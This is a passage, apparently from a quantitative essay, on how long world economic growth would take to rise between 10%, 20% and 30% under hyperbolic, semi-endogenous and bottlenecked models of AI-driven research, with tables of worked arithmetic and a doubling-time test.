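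Other estimates are about twice as high. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer fitted the same kind of law to world population. According to Roodman, Kremer got 1.03 in one version and 1.22 when he used data only up to 1960, just before birth rates began to fall worldwide. The difference from Roodman's estimate seems to come mainly from the method and the period covered. Kremer treated each deviation from the curve as a separate error, whereas Roodman's model lets a shock such as an epidemic affect all later growth. Kremer's use of population instead of output probably explains little of the difference, because Roodman's own estimate for population is 0.56, almost the same as for GWP.

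A hyperbolic path leads to a singularity whether B is 0.55 or 1, but the gaps are 1.8 times as long at 0.55 because they are proportional to 1/B (own arithmetic). The forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* tested whether growth had been proportional to output, which is the case B = 1. Roodman replied in a comment that the important question was whether B is above zero, because any positive value leads to a singularity.

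### How long before the singularity does each threshold fall?

Most bets and forecasting questions use growth over a completed year, so the formula for instantaneous rates needs a small adjustment. Output is proportional to τ^(−1/B), and a year earlier the time left was τ + 1. Growth over the past year is therefore

1 + r = ((τ + 1)/τ)^(1/B)

Raising both sides to the power B gives (1 + r)^B = 1 + 1/τ, and hence

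τ = 1/((1 + r)^B − 1)

This is exact for any growth rate. It gives the following dates, in years before the singularity (own arithmetic):

| Growth over the past year | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 61.0 | 33.3 |
| 10% | 18.6 | 10.0 |
| 15% | 12.5 | 6.7 |
| 20% | 9.5 | 5.0 |
| 25% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| 30% | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| 100% | 2.2 | 1.0 |

Growth takes 9.1 years to rise from 10% to 20% if B = 0.55 and 5 years if B = 1. Rising from 20% to 30%, the two ends of Cotra's range, takes another 3.0 or 1.7 years, respectively. Forecasters who use thresholds of 10% and 30% would therefore give dates 12.1 or 6.7 years apart for the same path.

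With B = 1, the formula reduces to τ = 1/r, so growth is 10% in the year that ends ten years before the singularity. In the following years it is 11.1%, 12.5%, 14.3%, 16.7%, 20%, 25%, 33.3%, 50% and 100% (own arithmetic). Growth takes five years to rise from 10% to 20% and four more to reach 100%.

Roodman's estimates of B range from 0.43 to 0.63, depending on whether he includes figures from before 10,000 BCE and whether he uses annual or ten-yearly data after 1950. The gap between 10% and 30% growth is 15.6 years when B is 0.43 and 10.6 years when B is 0.63. At Kremer's 1.22 it would be 5.5 years (own arithmetic). Roodman also got B = 1.70 for GWP per head, but that model fits badly. Its median simulated history, starting from the income of 10,000 BCE, reaches infinity before 6600 BCE.

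These gaps are for a smooth path. Roodman's model also includes random shocks, which would lengthen the gaps in some histories and shorten them in others. His equation has a constant loss term too, but at about 0.003% a year it makes no practical difference at 10% growth.

If the singularity falls in 2047, Roodman's median date, growth over the previous year passes 10% in 2028, 20% in 2037, 30% in 2040 and 100% in 2044. The spacing is more credible than the dates, because the same fit puts 2019 growth at about 7%, but actual growth was 2.9% (own arithmetic).

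### Why the lower threshold matters most

Since g = 1/(B × τ), the growth rate always doubles in half the time left before the singularity and triples in two-thirds of it. An economy growing at 10% therefore reaches 20% after about half its remaining time and 30% after about two-thirds. All higher thresholds fall in the last third, which lasts 6.4 years if B = 0.55 and 3.3 years if B = 1.

Small changes to a low threshold therefore shift its date substantially. With B = 0.55, lowering the threshold from 10% to 9% brings the date forward by 2.0 years, while lowering it from 30% to 29% brings the date forward by about eleven weeks (own arithmetic). Growth takes 42 years to rise from 3% to 10%, more than three times as long as it takes to rise from 10% to 30%.

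This pattern is particular to hyperbolic growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, studies feedback loops in which AI systems improve AI systems. In one of his examples, the growth rate is proportional to the logarithm of the level instead of to a power of it. The growth rate then rises exponentially, and it becomes infinite only after infinite time. For such a path, the gap between two thresholds depends on the ratio of the two growth rates. The table compares it with a hyperbolic path and with a path on which the rate rises in a straight line. The speeds are chosen to make the first gap about nine years in each case (own arithmetic):

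| How growth speeds up | From 10% to 20% | From 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous rate gains one point a year | 8.7 years | 8.0 years |
| Continuous rate doubles every ten years | 9.4 years | 5.3 years |
| Hyperbolic, B = 0.55 | 9.1 years | 3.0 years |

The time from 10% to 20% growth is thus a poor guide to the time from 20% to 30% unless we know how the acceleration itself changes. The hyperbolic law predicts three years between 20% and 30%, and a forecaster who expects gentler acceleration should expect a longer gap.

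### How much must the economy grow between thresholds?

The hyperbolic law links growth to the size of the economy, so each threshold also corresponds to a level of output. To raise the growth rate from g1 to g2, output must rise by a factor of (g2/g1)^(1/B). The following figures use instantaneous rates, converted from the annual percentages (own arithmetic):

| Rise in annual growth | Output multiplies by, B = 0.55 | Output multiplies by, B = 1 |
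|---|---|---|
| 10% to 20% | 3.3 | 1.9 |
| 20% to 30% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 10% to 30% | 6.3 | 2.8 |
| 30% to 100% | 5.8 | 2.6 |

With B = 0.55, the world economy must grow about sixfold to go from 10% to 30% growth. If the thresholds refer to growth over the past year, the factor is 6.9, because that measure lags behind the current rate.

These multiples show how long the law has to hold for a gap to be right. In Ord's view, researchers who use hyperbolic models generally expect them to stop matching reality before the singularity, but such a model can still fit well over a large rise. A path that follows the law from 10% to 30% and then levels off has the same gap between those thresholds as one that continues towards infinity.

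The law could also fail sooner. Roodman points out that the equation assumes innovations spread instantly, while real ones take time to adopt. His model also leaves out natural resource depletion. When he adds it to a simulated economy, output begins to explode and then collapses. Ord stresses the time each round of the feedback loop takes, for instance to design a better AI system and put it to work. Growth can approach a singularity only if that time keeps shrinking towards zero, so he expects the acceleration to end when it can't shrink further.

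If such a limit held world growth at 25%, the gap between 10% and 20% might be the same as before, but the economy would never reach 30%. A forecaster who uses the 30% threshold therefore needs both a value for B and confidence that the feedback will keep strengthening while output rises several-fold.

### Does it matter whether the rates are annual or continuous?

The gap formula uses continuous rates, but forecasters usually quote annual ones. A forecaster who puts an annual 10% straight into the formula, without converting it to 9.53%, places the crossing too late. The error is nearly the same for every threshold. To see why, start from the series for the logarithm:

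ln(1 + r) = r − r²/2 + r³/3 − …

For small r this is close to r × (1 − r/2). The reciprocal of 1 − r/2 is close to 1 + r/2, and so

1/ln(1 + r) ≈ 1/r + 1/2

The approximation works well even at high growth rates. At 10% the exact value is 10.49 and the approximation is 10.5. At 30% they are 3.81 and 3.83, and at 100% they are 1.44 and 1.5 (own arithmetic).

Dividing by B turns these numbers into years before the singularity. Confusing annual and continuous rates therefore moves each date by about 0.5/B years, which is 0.9 years with B = 0.55 and half a year with B = 1. The gap between two thresholds hardly changes, because both dates move by almost the same amount. The table shows this for B = 0.55, with dates again in years before the singularity (own arithmetic):

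| What "growth of r" means | 10% | 20% | 30% | Gap from 10% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A continuous rate of r | 18.2 | 9.1 | 6.1 | 12.1 |
| An instantaneous rate equivalent to r a year | 19.1 | 10.0 | 6.9 | 12.1 |
| Growth of r over the past year | 18.6 | 9.5 | 6.4 | 12.1 |

The three gaps differ by about nine days. The date for growth over the past year falls between the other two because that measure trails the instantaneous rate by nearly half a year, which cancels part of the 0.9-year shift. With B = 1 the lag cancels the whole shift, so a continuous rate of 10% and 10% growth over the past year occur at the same moment.

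The gap does change if the two thresholds use different conventions. If one forecaster means an annual rate of 10% and another means a continuous rate of 30%, their dates are 13.0 years apart instead of 12.1. The extra 0.9 years is small compared with a 12-year gap, but it would be nearly a third of the gap between 20% and 30%.

### Does the law fit the history of growth?

The three dates Davidson takes from Roodman's data, 5000 BCE, 1400 and shortly after 1900, provide a rough test. Each step is a tenfold rise in growth. On a hyperbolic path, a tenfold rise from g takes 0.9/(B × g) years, so each step should take a tenth as long as the one before (own arithmetic):

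| Rise in growth | Actual time | Law with B = 0.55 | Law with B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% to 0.3% | about 6,400 years | 5,450 years | 3,000 years |
| 0.3% to 3% | about 500 years | 545 years | 300 years |
| 3% to 30% | more than 120 years so far | 55 years | 30 years |

The first two steps imply B values of 0.47 and 0.60, on either side of Roodman's estimate of 0.55. B = 1 predicts steps that are much too short. This shows that the gap formula gives about the right spacing over several thousand years, but it doesn't independently confirm 0.55, because Roodman estimated B from the same data.

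The crossing dates are uncertain. Roodman's table of GWP shows average growth of only 2.2% a year between 1913 and 1940, and growth first exceeded 3% after 1950. If we date the 3% crossing to 1950, the step from 0.3% takes 550 years and implies B = 0.55. The table also shows growth of 0.31% a year between 1000 and 1100, but growth then fell back and turned slightly negative in the 1300s. Counting 1000–1100 as the first crossing of 0.3% would stretch the step to about 950 years and imply B = 0.32 (own arithmetic).

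The prediction in the last row clearly failed. With B = 0.55, the law would have brought 30% growth by about 1960 counting from shortly after 1900, or by about 2005 counting from 1950. Output rose by a factor of 8.8 between 1960 and 2019, which under the law should have made the growth rate 3.3 times higher. Instead, growth slowed from 4.7% a year in the 1950s to 3.6% between 2010 and 2019 (own arithmetic).

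Davidson attributes the break to a change in how income affected fertility. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who produced more ideas, which raised output again. After that, people had fewer children as they became richer, so extra output no longer brought extra researchers. In his argument for explosive growth, AI systems restore this feedback loop. The gaps of nine and three years therefore apply if AI restores the loop to about its former strength.

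## How do the gaps change in models where ideas get harder to find?

If each new idea takes more research than the last, growth may rise from 20% to 30% in a third of the time it took to rise from 10% to 20%, or in about the same time, or it may never reach 30%. Which of these happens depends mainly on where the extra research effort comes from. When the research workforce grows at a steady pace, the growth rate levels off at a ceiling. When AI does the research, growth may follow the hyperbolic path, and B then depends on how research works instead of on the history of world output.

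### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones introduced the semi-endogenous growth model in 1995. Ord writes its central equation as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. L is research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. Jones assumes that λ is at most 1 because some researchers duplicate each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β (beta, distinct from B) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1.8, doubling A cuts the growth rate that a given research team can produce to 29% of what it was (own arithmetic).

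Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

g = δ × L^λ × A^(−β)

The calculations below assume that output grows at the same rate as ideas. This is reasonable when output is proportional to technology and the workforce is constant, but it fails when machines replace workers in production. The thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30% are continuous rates, equivalent to annual growth of 10.5%, 22.1% and 35.0%. Defining them as annual rates instead would barely change the gaps on a hyperbolic path, but it can shorten them a lot when growth is close to a ceiling (own arithmetic).

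### Research effort that grows at a steady rate

Suppose research labour grows at a constant continuous rate n. Taking logarithms of the growth equation gives

ln g = ln δ + λ ln L − β ln A

In this equation ln L rises at the rate n and ln A at the rate g, while δ stays the same. The proportional change in g is therefore λn − βg, and

dg/dt = g × (λn − βg)

A growing research workforce raises growth through λn, and harder ideas hold it back through βg. The drag gets stronger as growth rises, and the two cancel when g = λn/β. That is the ceiling, G. Growth accelerates slowly at first, then fastest at half the ceiling, and then levels off, tracing an S-curve. Solving the equation gives the time between two thresholds:

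gap = (1/λn) × ln[ g2 × (G − g1) / (g1 × (G − g2)) ]

The following gaps are for λn = 0.5 (own arithmetic):

| Ceiling on growth | From 10% to 20% | From 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.6 years | never |
| 31% | 2.7 years | 5.6 years |
| 35% | 2.4 years | 3.0 years |
| 40% | 2.2 years | 2.2 years |
| 60% | 1.8 years | 1.4 years |

With a ceiling of 35%, growth takes longer to rise from 20% to 30% than from 10% to 20%, which never happens on a hyperbolic path. Lowering the ceiling to 31% adds about three months to the gap between 10% and 20%, and two and a half years to the gap between 20% and 30%. If the thresholds were annual rates, the gap between 20% and 30% would be 2.0 years instead of 3.0 with a ceiling of 35%, and 2.7 years instead of 5.6 with a ceiling of 31% (own arithmetic).

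The ceiling depends on the ratio λ/β and on how fast research effort grows. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of economists' models, uses an estimate of about 1/3 for λ/β, taken from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that ratio, research effort must grow at three times the ceiling rate. A ceiling of 10% requires research effort to double every 2.3 years, a ceiling of 20% every 14 months, and a ceiling of 30% every 9 months (own arithmetic).

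The number of human researchers could not grow that fast for long. If it grew with world population, at about 0.9% a year, the ceiling would be 0.3% a year (own arithmetic). Computing hardware has grown much faster. Trammell and Korinek report that the capacity of Nvidia's AI chips has doubled about every ten months for six years, a continuous rate of 83% a year. They estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers.

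If research effort grew with that hardware and λ were 0.6, λn would be 0.5, as in the table. With λ/β = 1/3, the ceiling would be a continuous rate of 27.7%, or 32.0% a year. Growth would then reach an annual rate of 30% but never a continuous rate of 30%. Whether the threshold is defined as an annual or a continuous rate moves dates by less than a year on a hyperbolic path, but here it could determine whether growth passes the threshold at all. The annual rate would take 2.6 years to rise from 10% to 20% and another 4.4 to reach 30% (own arithmetic).

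### AI that does the research

AI changes the equation because better AI software adds researchers. Let A measure the efficiency of AI software and C the amount of computing power, or compute, devoted to research. The number of AI researchers is then L = C × A. Substituting this into the growth equation gives

g = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

If compute is constant, the growth rate is proportional to A raised to the power B = λ − β. When λ is greater than β, growth is hyperbolic, and the gaps are 5/B and 1.67/B years, as before. Each improvement in software adds AI researchers, and growth accelerates because they more than make up for ideas getting harder to find. When λ is less than β, the added researchers don't make up for the harder ideas, and growth slows unless compute increases.

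Researchers call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, and growth accelerates at constant compute when it is above 1. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, although the 90% intervals for two of them extend below 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, arrives at 1.07 for the efficiency of running AI systems. The estimates differ widely between fields:

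| Field | λ/β | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Research across the economy | about 0.33 | Trammell and Korinek |
| The same, allowing for a decline in average researcher ability | about 0.6 | Trammell and Korinek |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | Tadepalli |
| Efficiency of running AI systems | 1.07 | Tadepalli |
| Three subfields of AI research | 1.2–1.9 | Chan and colleagues |
| Semiconductors | about 5 | Trammell and Korinek |

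The semiconductor figure assumes that chip research gained nothing from progress in other industries. The estimates for AI may also be too high. As Chan and colleagues point out, compute grew rapidly over the period they cover, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the added compute.

The ratio λ/β shows whether growth accelerates, but the gaps also depend on the size of λ and β. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, B is 0.2, and the gaps are 25 and 8.3 years. Doubling both to λ = 1.4 and β = 1 leaves the ratio unchanged but halves the gaps (own arithmetic). This is a practical problem because, as Trammell and Korinek note, Bloom's method can estimate λ/β but can't distinguish low values of both from high values of both.

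Chan and colleagues give separate values for λ and β. They average the estimates for the three subfields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so B is 0.39. (Jones's limit of 1 on λ would rule out this value of λ.) If output followed the same law, the gaps would be 12.8 and 4.3 years (own arithmetic). But they calculate that AI progress would become ten times faster in about 17 months. This is shorter, even with the same exponent, because they start from software that doubles in efficiency every 4.5 months, and gaps on a hyperbolic path are shorter when growth is already fast. Their figure treats 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling. If it is the doubling time at the starting rate, the answer is 15 months (own arithmetic).

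So a rapid acceleration in AI software does not imply short gaps between thresholds for world output. The gaps for output would match those for software only if output grew as fast as the software.

#### When compute also grows

If compute grows at a continuous rate c, the same steps as before give

dg/dt = g × (λc + B × g)

Growing compute and the feedback from better software now both raise the growth rate. With λc = 0.2 and B = 0.55, the gaps are 2.5 and 1.2 years, compared with 9.1 and 3.0 when compute is constant. Growing compute shortens the gap between 10% and 20% the most, because at 10% growth it adds 0.2 to the bracket, while the software feedback adds only 0.055 (own arithmetic).

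Compute also matters when λ is less than β. B is then negative and growth has a ceiling of λc/(β − λ) instead of λn/β. Trammell and Korinek derive the same formula with population growth in place of c. With λ/β = 1/3, automating research raises the ceiling from a third to a half of the growth rate of inputs. If compute doubled every ten months, the ceiling would rise from 27.7% to 41.6%. With λ = 0.6, growth would then pass all three thresholds, with gaps of 2.2 and 2.1 years between them (own arithmetic). If compute later stopped growing, economic growth would fall, so an economy could grow by more than 30% a year for a few years and then by less than 10%.

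#### When people and AI share the work

Ord's equation leaves out human researchers. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add them, which makes research labour the sum of human researchers and AI copies. Suppose the number of people and the amount of compute are constant, and AI supplies a share s of total research labour. Research labour then grows at s × g, because only the AI part grows, and

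dg/dt = (s × λ − β) × g²

Growth accelerates only when s, the share of effective research labour that AI supplies, is above β/λ, which is 72% with Chan and colleagues' values. Below that share, growth would slow as ideas became harder to find.

The transition mainly lengthens the gap between 10% and 20% growth. If AI supplied 90% of research labour when growth reached 10%, that gap would be about 15.5 years instead of 12.8, and the gap from 20% to 30% would be about 4.4 years instead of 4.3. The second gap barely changes because, by the time growth reaches 20%, AI supplies nearly all the research labour and the path is almost hyperbolic (own arithmetic).

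#### When machines also do the production

Automating production strengthens the feedback because more output then pays for more machines, which produce more output. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, output is proportional to A × K^α, where K is capital, such as machines and buildings, and α measures how much output depends on it. If capital does the research and grows in line with output, the growth rate of output follows a power law with

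B = λ − β × (1 − α)

The drag from harder ideas is multiplied by 1 − α because part of each rise in output comes from additional capital and needs no new ideas. With λ = 0.6 and β = 1.8, which give the economy-wide ratio of 1/3, B is −0.6 when α is one third. When α is 0.95, B is 0.51 and the gaps are 9.8 and 3.3 years (own arithmetic). This B is close to Roodman's 0.55, but the match depends on the assumed λ. With λ = 1 and β = 3, which give the same ratio, B would be 0.85 at the same α.

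Trammell and Korinek put the share of income that goes to natural resources below 5%, so 0.95 is a plausible value for α if machines could do all work. Low returns to research across the economy therefore make hyperbolic growth unlikely if AI automates only research, but don't rule it out if AI also automates production.

### Growth that accelerates without a singularity

Ord's logarithmic example lies between exponential and hyperbolic growth. Its growth rate is g = k × ln A, and ln A rises at the rate g, so

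dg/dt = k × g

The gap from 10% to 20% is ln 2/k, or 0.69/k years, and the gap from 20% to 30% is ln 1.5/k, or 0.41/k years.

Ord suggests this could happen if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity grew in proportion to the logarithm of their number. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had proposed the same form because he doubted that knowledge could become infinite in a finite world. Ord concedes that the conditions are narrow, since growth could easily drop out of this range if ideas got harder to find or researchers got in each other's way.

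Trammell and Korinek reach the same equation by a different route. Suppose technology grows at a constant rate but machines can replace workers in production. Output is then roughly A × K, where A is the number of machines one machine can build in a year. As machines get better at building machines, the growth rate of output rises at the rate of technology growth, so k is that rate (own arithmetic):

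| Growth of technology (k) | From 10% to 20% | From 20% to 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 34.7 years | 20.3 years |
| 5% a year | 13.9 years | 8.1 years |
| 10% a year | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |

Technology that makes workers more productive has improved by about 2% a year since the Industrial Revolution, according to Trammell and Korinek. If AI raised growth only through this technology, and the technology kept improving at 2% a year, decades would separate the thresholds. But if one machine could build several others in a year, output growth could pass 10%, 20% and 30% almost at once when the machines arrived.

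Scarce land or other natural resources would stop this acceleration. If the model includes a fixed resource, output growth settles at the growth rate of technology divided by the resource's share of income. With a share of 5%, technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 20%, and 1.5% gives 30% (own arithmetic). Trammell and Korinek call the limit a technicality when the share is this small, but it matters for a 30% threshold because small changes in technology growth can move the limit above or below it.

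### How does generation time limit the higher thresholds?

Jones's equation treats the feedback as instantaneous. Ord instead models it as a series of rounds and calls the time each round takes its generation time. He proves that a singularity requires the generation times to add up to a finite total and A to grow without limit. If the total is infinite, larger improvements in each round can't produce a singularity.

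Two of his examples show how sharp the division is. If the nth round takes 1/n as long as the first, there is no singularity, even if every round multiplies A by an enormous factor. If the time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a singularity, even if each round adds only a small and diminishing amount to A.

Ord says a round of improvement takes seconds for the software tools around a model, months for training methods, and decades for a successor to today's chip-making machines. He doubts that the short rounds could drive progress for long if the slower parts did not change.

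A minimum generation time caps growth if each round raises output by the same proportion. If each round raises output by 10%, growth of 10% a year requires a round every 11.4 months, 20% requires one every 5.7 months, and 30% requires one every 3.8 months. If no round can take less than six months, growth can't exceed 19%. With a minimum of four months, the limit is 28.6%, so the economy passes 20% but not 30% (own arithmetic).

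Growth can still look hyperbolic until it nears the limit. If each round raises output by 10% and is 10% shorter than the one before, the path is hyperbolic with B of about 1.05, and the growth rate rises from 10% to 20% in about 4.8 years (own arithmetic). A four-month minimum on the length of a round would not show up in that record. Ord expects a period of acceleration, then faster but steady growth, and finally a plateau when AI systems approach the limits of what they can do.

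### What does the ratio of the two gaps reveal?

Nearly all the models above are versions of one equation:

dg/dt = g × (p + q × g)

Here p is the acceleration from inputs that grow on their own, such as compute, and q is the strength of the feedback from technology. Dividing the gap from 20% to 30% by the gap from 10% to 20% removes the overall speed of the process and leaves a number that depends only on the shape of the path (own arithmetic):

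| Path | p and q | Second gap divided by first |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic | p zero, q positive | 0.33 |
| AI research with growing compute | both positive | between 0.33 and 0.58 |
| Ord's case between exponential and hyperbolic | p positive, q zero | 0.58 |
| S-curve with a ceiling above 40% | p positive, q negative | between 0.58 and 1 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 40% | p positive, q negative | 1.00 |
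| S-curve with a ceiling between 30% and 40% | p positive, q negative | above 1 |

The ratio is 0.49 in the example with λc = 0.2 and B = 0.55, and 1.25 for the S-curve with a ceiling of 35%. With annual percentages, the hyperbolic ratio is still 0.33 and Ord's case gives 0.56, but the S-curve gives only 0.95 (own arithmetic). A change in who does the research can move the ratio outside the table's range, as in the example where AI's share of research labour starts at 90% and the ratio is 0.28.

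The test works best on a forecast. Suppose a forecaster expects 10% growth in 2035, 20% in 2040 and 30% in 2042. The ratio of the second gap to the first is 0.4, so the forecaster expects something close to a hyperbolic path. If the last date is 2045 instead, the ratio is 1, which means the growth rate is either rising in a straight line or approaching a ceiling of about 40%. Ord similarly warns that monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might suggest hyperbolic growth, but there is no singularity if the rate keeps rising by ten points a month.

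The test is harder to apply to measured growth because small errors in the dates change the ratio a lot. On a hyperbolic path with B = 1, the gaps are 5 and 1.67 years, a ratio of 0.33. Dating the 20% crossing one year too early makes the gaps 4 and 2.67 years, and the resulting ratio of 0.67 looks like an S-curve. Dating it one year too late gives a ratio of 0.11. With B = 0.55, the same errors give ratios of 0.50 and 0.20 (own arithmetic). Dates based on official annual figures could easily be off by a year.

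A ratio near 0.33 also describes only the path between 10% and 30% growth. Ord argues that no measurement over a limited range can show whether growth is heading for a singularity, because that depends on how the feedback behaves at every higher level of technology.

### Would compute or coordination impose a ceiling?

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that feedback from automated AI research could overcome the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Much of the debate since then has been about whether other inputs would limit that feedback. If they did, growth might follow an S-curve instead of a hyperbolic path, and higher thresholds would be reached later or never.

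#### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute both to run and to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu examine whether more thinking can replace experiments, for example by choosing and designing them better. They use the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1, labour and compute can largely replace each other, and growth explodes if λ is greater than β. If it is exactly 1, growth explodes if λ times labour's weight in research is greater than β, which is a harder condition to meet. If it is below 1, compute is a bottleneck, and growth explodes only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because growth would then explode even with a constant number of human researchers.

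To estimate the elasticity, they compared wages, compute prices, staff numbers and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two inputs are good substitutes if a firm buys much more compute per researcher when compute gets cheaper relative to wages. The estimated elasticity was 2.58. They then counted experiments instead of raw compute, assuming that experiments must grow with the size of the leading models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

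The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm spent a third as much compute on research as on training in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the −0.10 estimate, because it amounts to holding the number of large experiments constant.

If compute is a bottleneck, research effort eventually grows only as fast as compute does. The growth equation becomes

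dg/dt = g × (λc − βg)

and the ceiling is λc/β (own derivation). With constant compute, growth rises for a while and then falls. With growing compute, it follows the same S-curve as steadily growing research labour. Chan and colleagues think small experiments may be enough. Researchers can already extrapolate from very small scales, and more research might improve the extrapolation, but whether the results hold for the largest models is still unknown.

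#### Research in parallel

In Jones's equation, doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, disputes this. He argues that a robot factory could not double its productivity in ten minutes even with unlimited engineers, because some steps have to wait for the results of others. Training an AI model also involves steps that must wait, and a million AI researchers would also have to divide up the work and learn from one another's results.

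In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer: research effort, or the technology for using that effort in parallel. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is an example of the latter. He distinguishes three outcomes, which affect the gaps in different ways:

| Improvement in the technology for parallel work | Trammell's outcome | Effect on the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort | Explosion as in the standard model | None |
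| Slower than research effort but faster than technology in general | Slower explosion | Both gaps lengthen |
| Only fast enough for steady exponential growth | Higher growth without lasting acceleration | Growth may never reach the higher thresholds |

Trammell thinks an explosion could still happen despite these limits. AI researchers can start with identical knowledge and share their notes and code, so automation could allow a large one-time jump in how many can work together. He argues only that the usual evidence is incomplete. If software has improved more slowly than research effort, his model also predicts no explosion. If it has improved faster, the outcome also depends on how quickly parallel work improves, which researchers have barely studied. He proposes giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents and recording when extra agents stop helping.

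A limit on parallel research does not necessarily cap output growth. In Trammell and Korinek's model with machines that build machines, technology can grow at a constant rate while output growth keeps accelerating. The limit then changes the acceleration from hyperbolic to exponential, and the ratio of the gaps from 0.33 to 0.58.

#### Tasks that only people can do

Tadepalli's model replaces research labour with a range of research tasks, some of which only people can do. For growth to keep accelerating at constant compute, the share of tasks left to people must shrink fast enough, or people will remain the bottleneck however efficient AI becomes. AI must also become more efficient at the tasks it can do, because taking on more tasks spreads the same compute more thinly.

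This partly answers the objection that people would become a bottleneck. AI doesn't have to automate every task, as long as the human share keeps falling quickly. But Tadepalli's model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers, so it doesn't address Whitfill and Wu's question about experiments.

Tadepalli estimates the two conditions from recent AI progress and draws 200,000 combinations of the uncertain inputs. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, though he warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The estimated return is 1.07 on efficiency, with a range of 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 on the share of tasks AI can do. The lower of the two returns, usually the one on efficiency, determines the long-run outcome.

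In the long run, B in this model is β × (lower return − 1). If β is 1 and output keeps pace with software, a return of 1.07 gives a B of 0.07 and gaps of 71 and 24 years. A return of 2.21, the top of Tadepalli's range for the lower return, gives gaps of 4.1 and 1.4 years. At the median return of 0.99, growth never accelerates for long without more compute (own arithmetic). Tadepalli attributes 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs to the speed of efficiency gains. Published estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

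## Where does a doubling-time test fall among the growth-rate thresholds?

The world economy passes Christiano's test if it completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. On a hyperbolic path, that four-year doubling ends when growth over the past year is between 20% and 30%. If AI output grows quickly inside an otherwise ordinary economy, the doubling may not end until growth is about 50%.

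The result depends on whether "before" means that the four-year doubling must finish by the start of the one-year doubling or only by its end. An economy that doubles in one year, without having shrunk over the previous three, has also at least doubled over the four years ending at the same moment, so almost every path would pass under the second reading. AI Impacts uses the first, and so do the calculations below.

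### The test on a hyperbolic path

Since output on a hyperbolic path is proportional to τ^(−1/B), a doubling of length D that ends τ years before the singularity satisfies

((τ + D)/τ)^(1/B) = 2

Raising both sides to the power B and solving for τ gives

τ = D/(2^B − 1)

A four-year doubling therefore ends 8.6 years before the singularity if B = 0.55, and four years before it if B = 1. Growth over the past year is then 22.1% or 25.0%. Both figures are above the 18.9% that a four-year doubling implies at constant growth, because a four-year average lags behind the current rate. The same holds for the eight-year and two-year doublings (own arithmetic):

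| Doubling just completed | Constant growth | Growth over the past year, B = 0.55 | Growth over the past year, B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 9.1% | 10.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 years | 18.9% | 22.1% | 25.0% |
| 2 years | 41.4% | 46.1% | 50.0% |
| 1 year | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With B = 0.55, the four-year doubling ends about ten months after growth passes 20% and 2.2 years before it passes 30%. With B = 1, the doubling ends a year after growth passes 20% and eight months before it passes 30%. The doubling ends between the two thresholds for any B from 0.2 to 1.7 (own arithmetic).

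The one-year doubling ends at τ = 1/(2^B − 1) and starts a year earlier. The economy passes the test if the four-year doubling ends before that start:

4/(2^B − 1) > 1/(2^B − 1) + 1

Multiplying both sides by 2^B − 1 leaves 4 > 2^B, so every hyperbolic path with B below 2 passes. Each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B, which makes the next doubling shorter by the same factor. The doubling just before the first one-year doubling therefore takes 2^B years. If that is less than four, output has already doubled within four years when the one-year doubling begins (own arithmetic):

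| B | Length of the doubling before the first one-year doubling | Growth over the past year when the four-year doubling ends | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.5 years | 22.1% | Passes by 5.5 years |
| 1 | 2 years | 25.0% | Passes by 2 years |
| 1.22 | 2.3 years | 26.5% | Passes by 1.3 years |
| 1.70 | 3.2 years | 30.0% | Passes by 4 months |
| 2 | 4 years | 32.3% | Exactly on the boundary |
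| 2.5 | 5.7 years | 36.2% | Fails by 4 months |

The economy would pass the doubling-time test even at the highest historical estimate of B, 1.70, which comes from Roodman's badly fitting model of output per head. If growth is hyperbolic at roughly its historical strength, the economy should therefore pass. It can fail only if growth speeds up much more sharply than it has on average, or follows a different kind of path.

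### Has world output ever failed the test?

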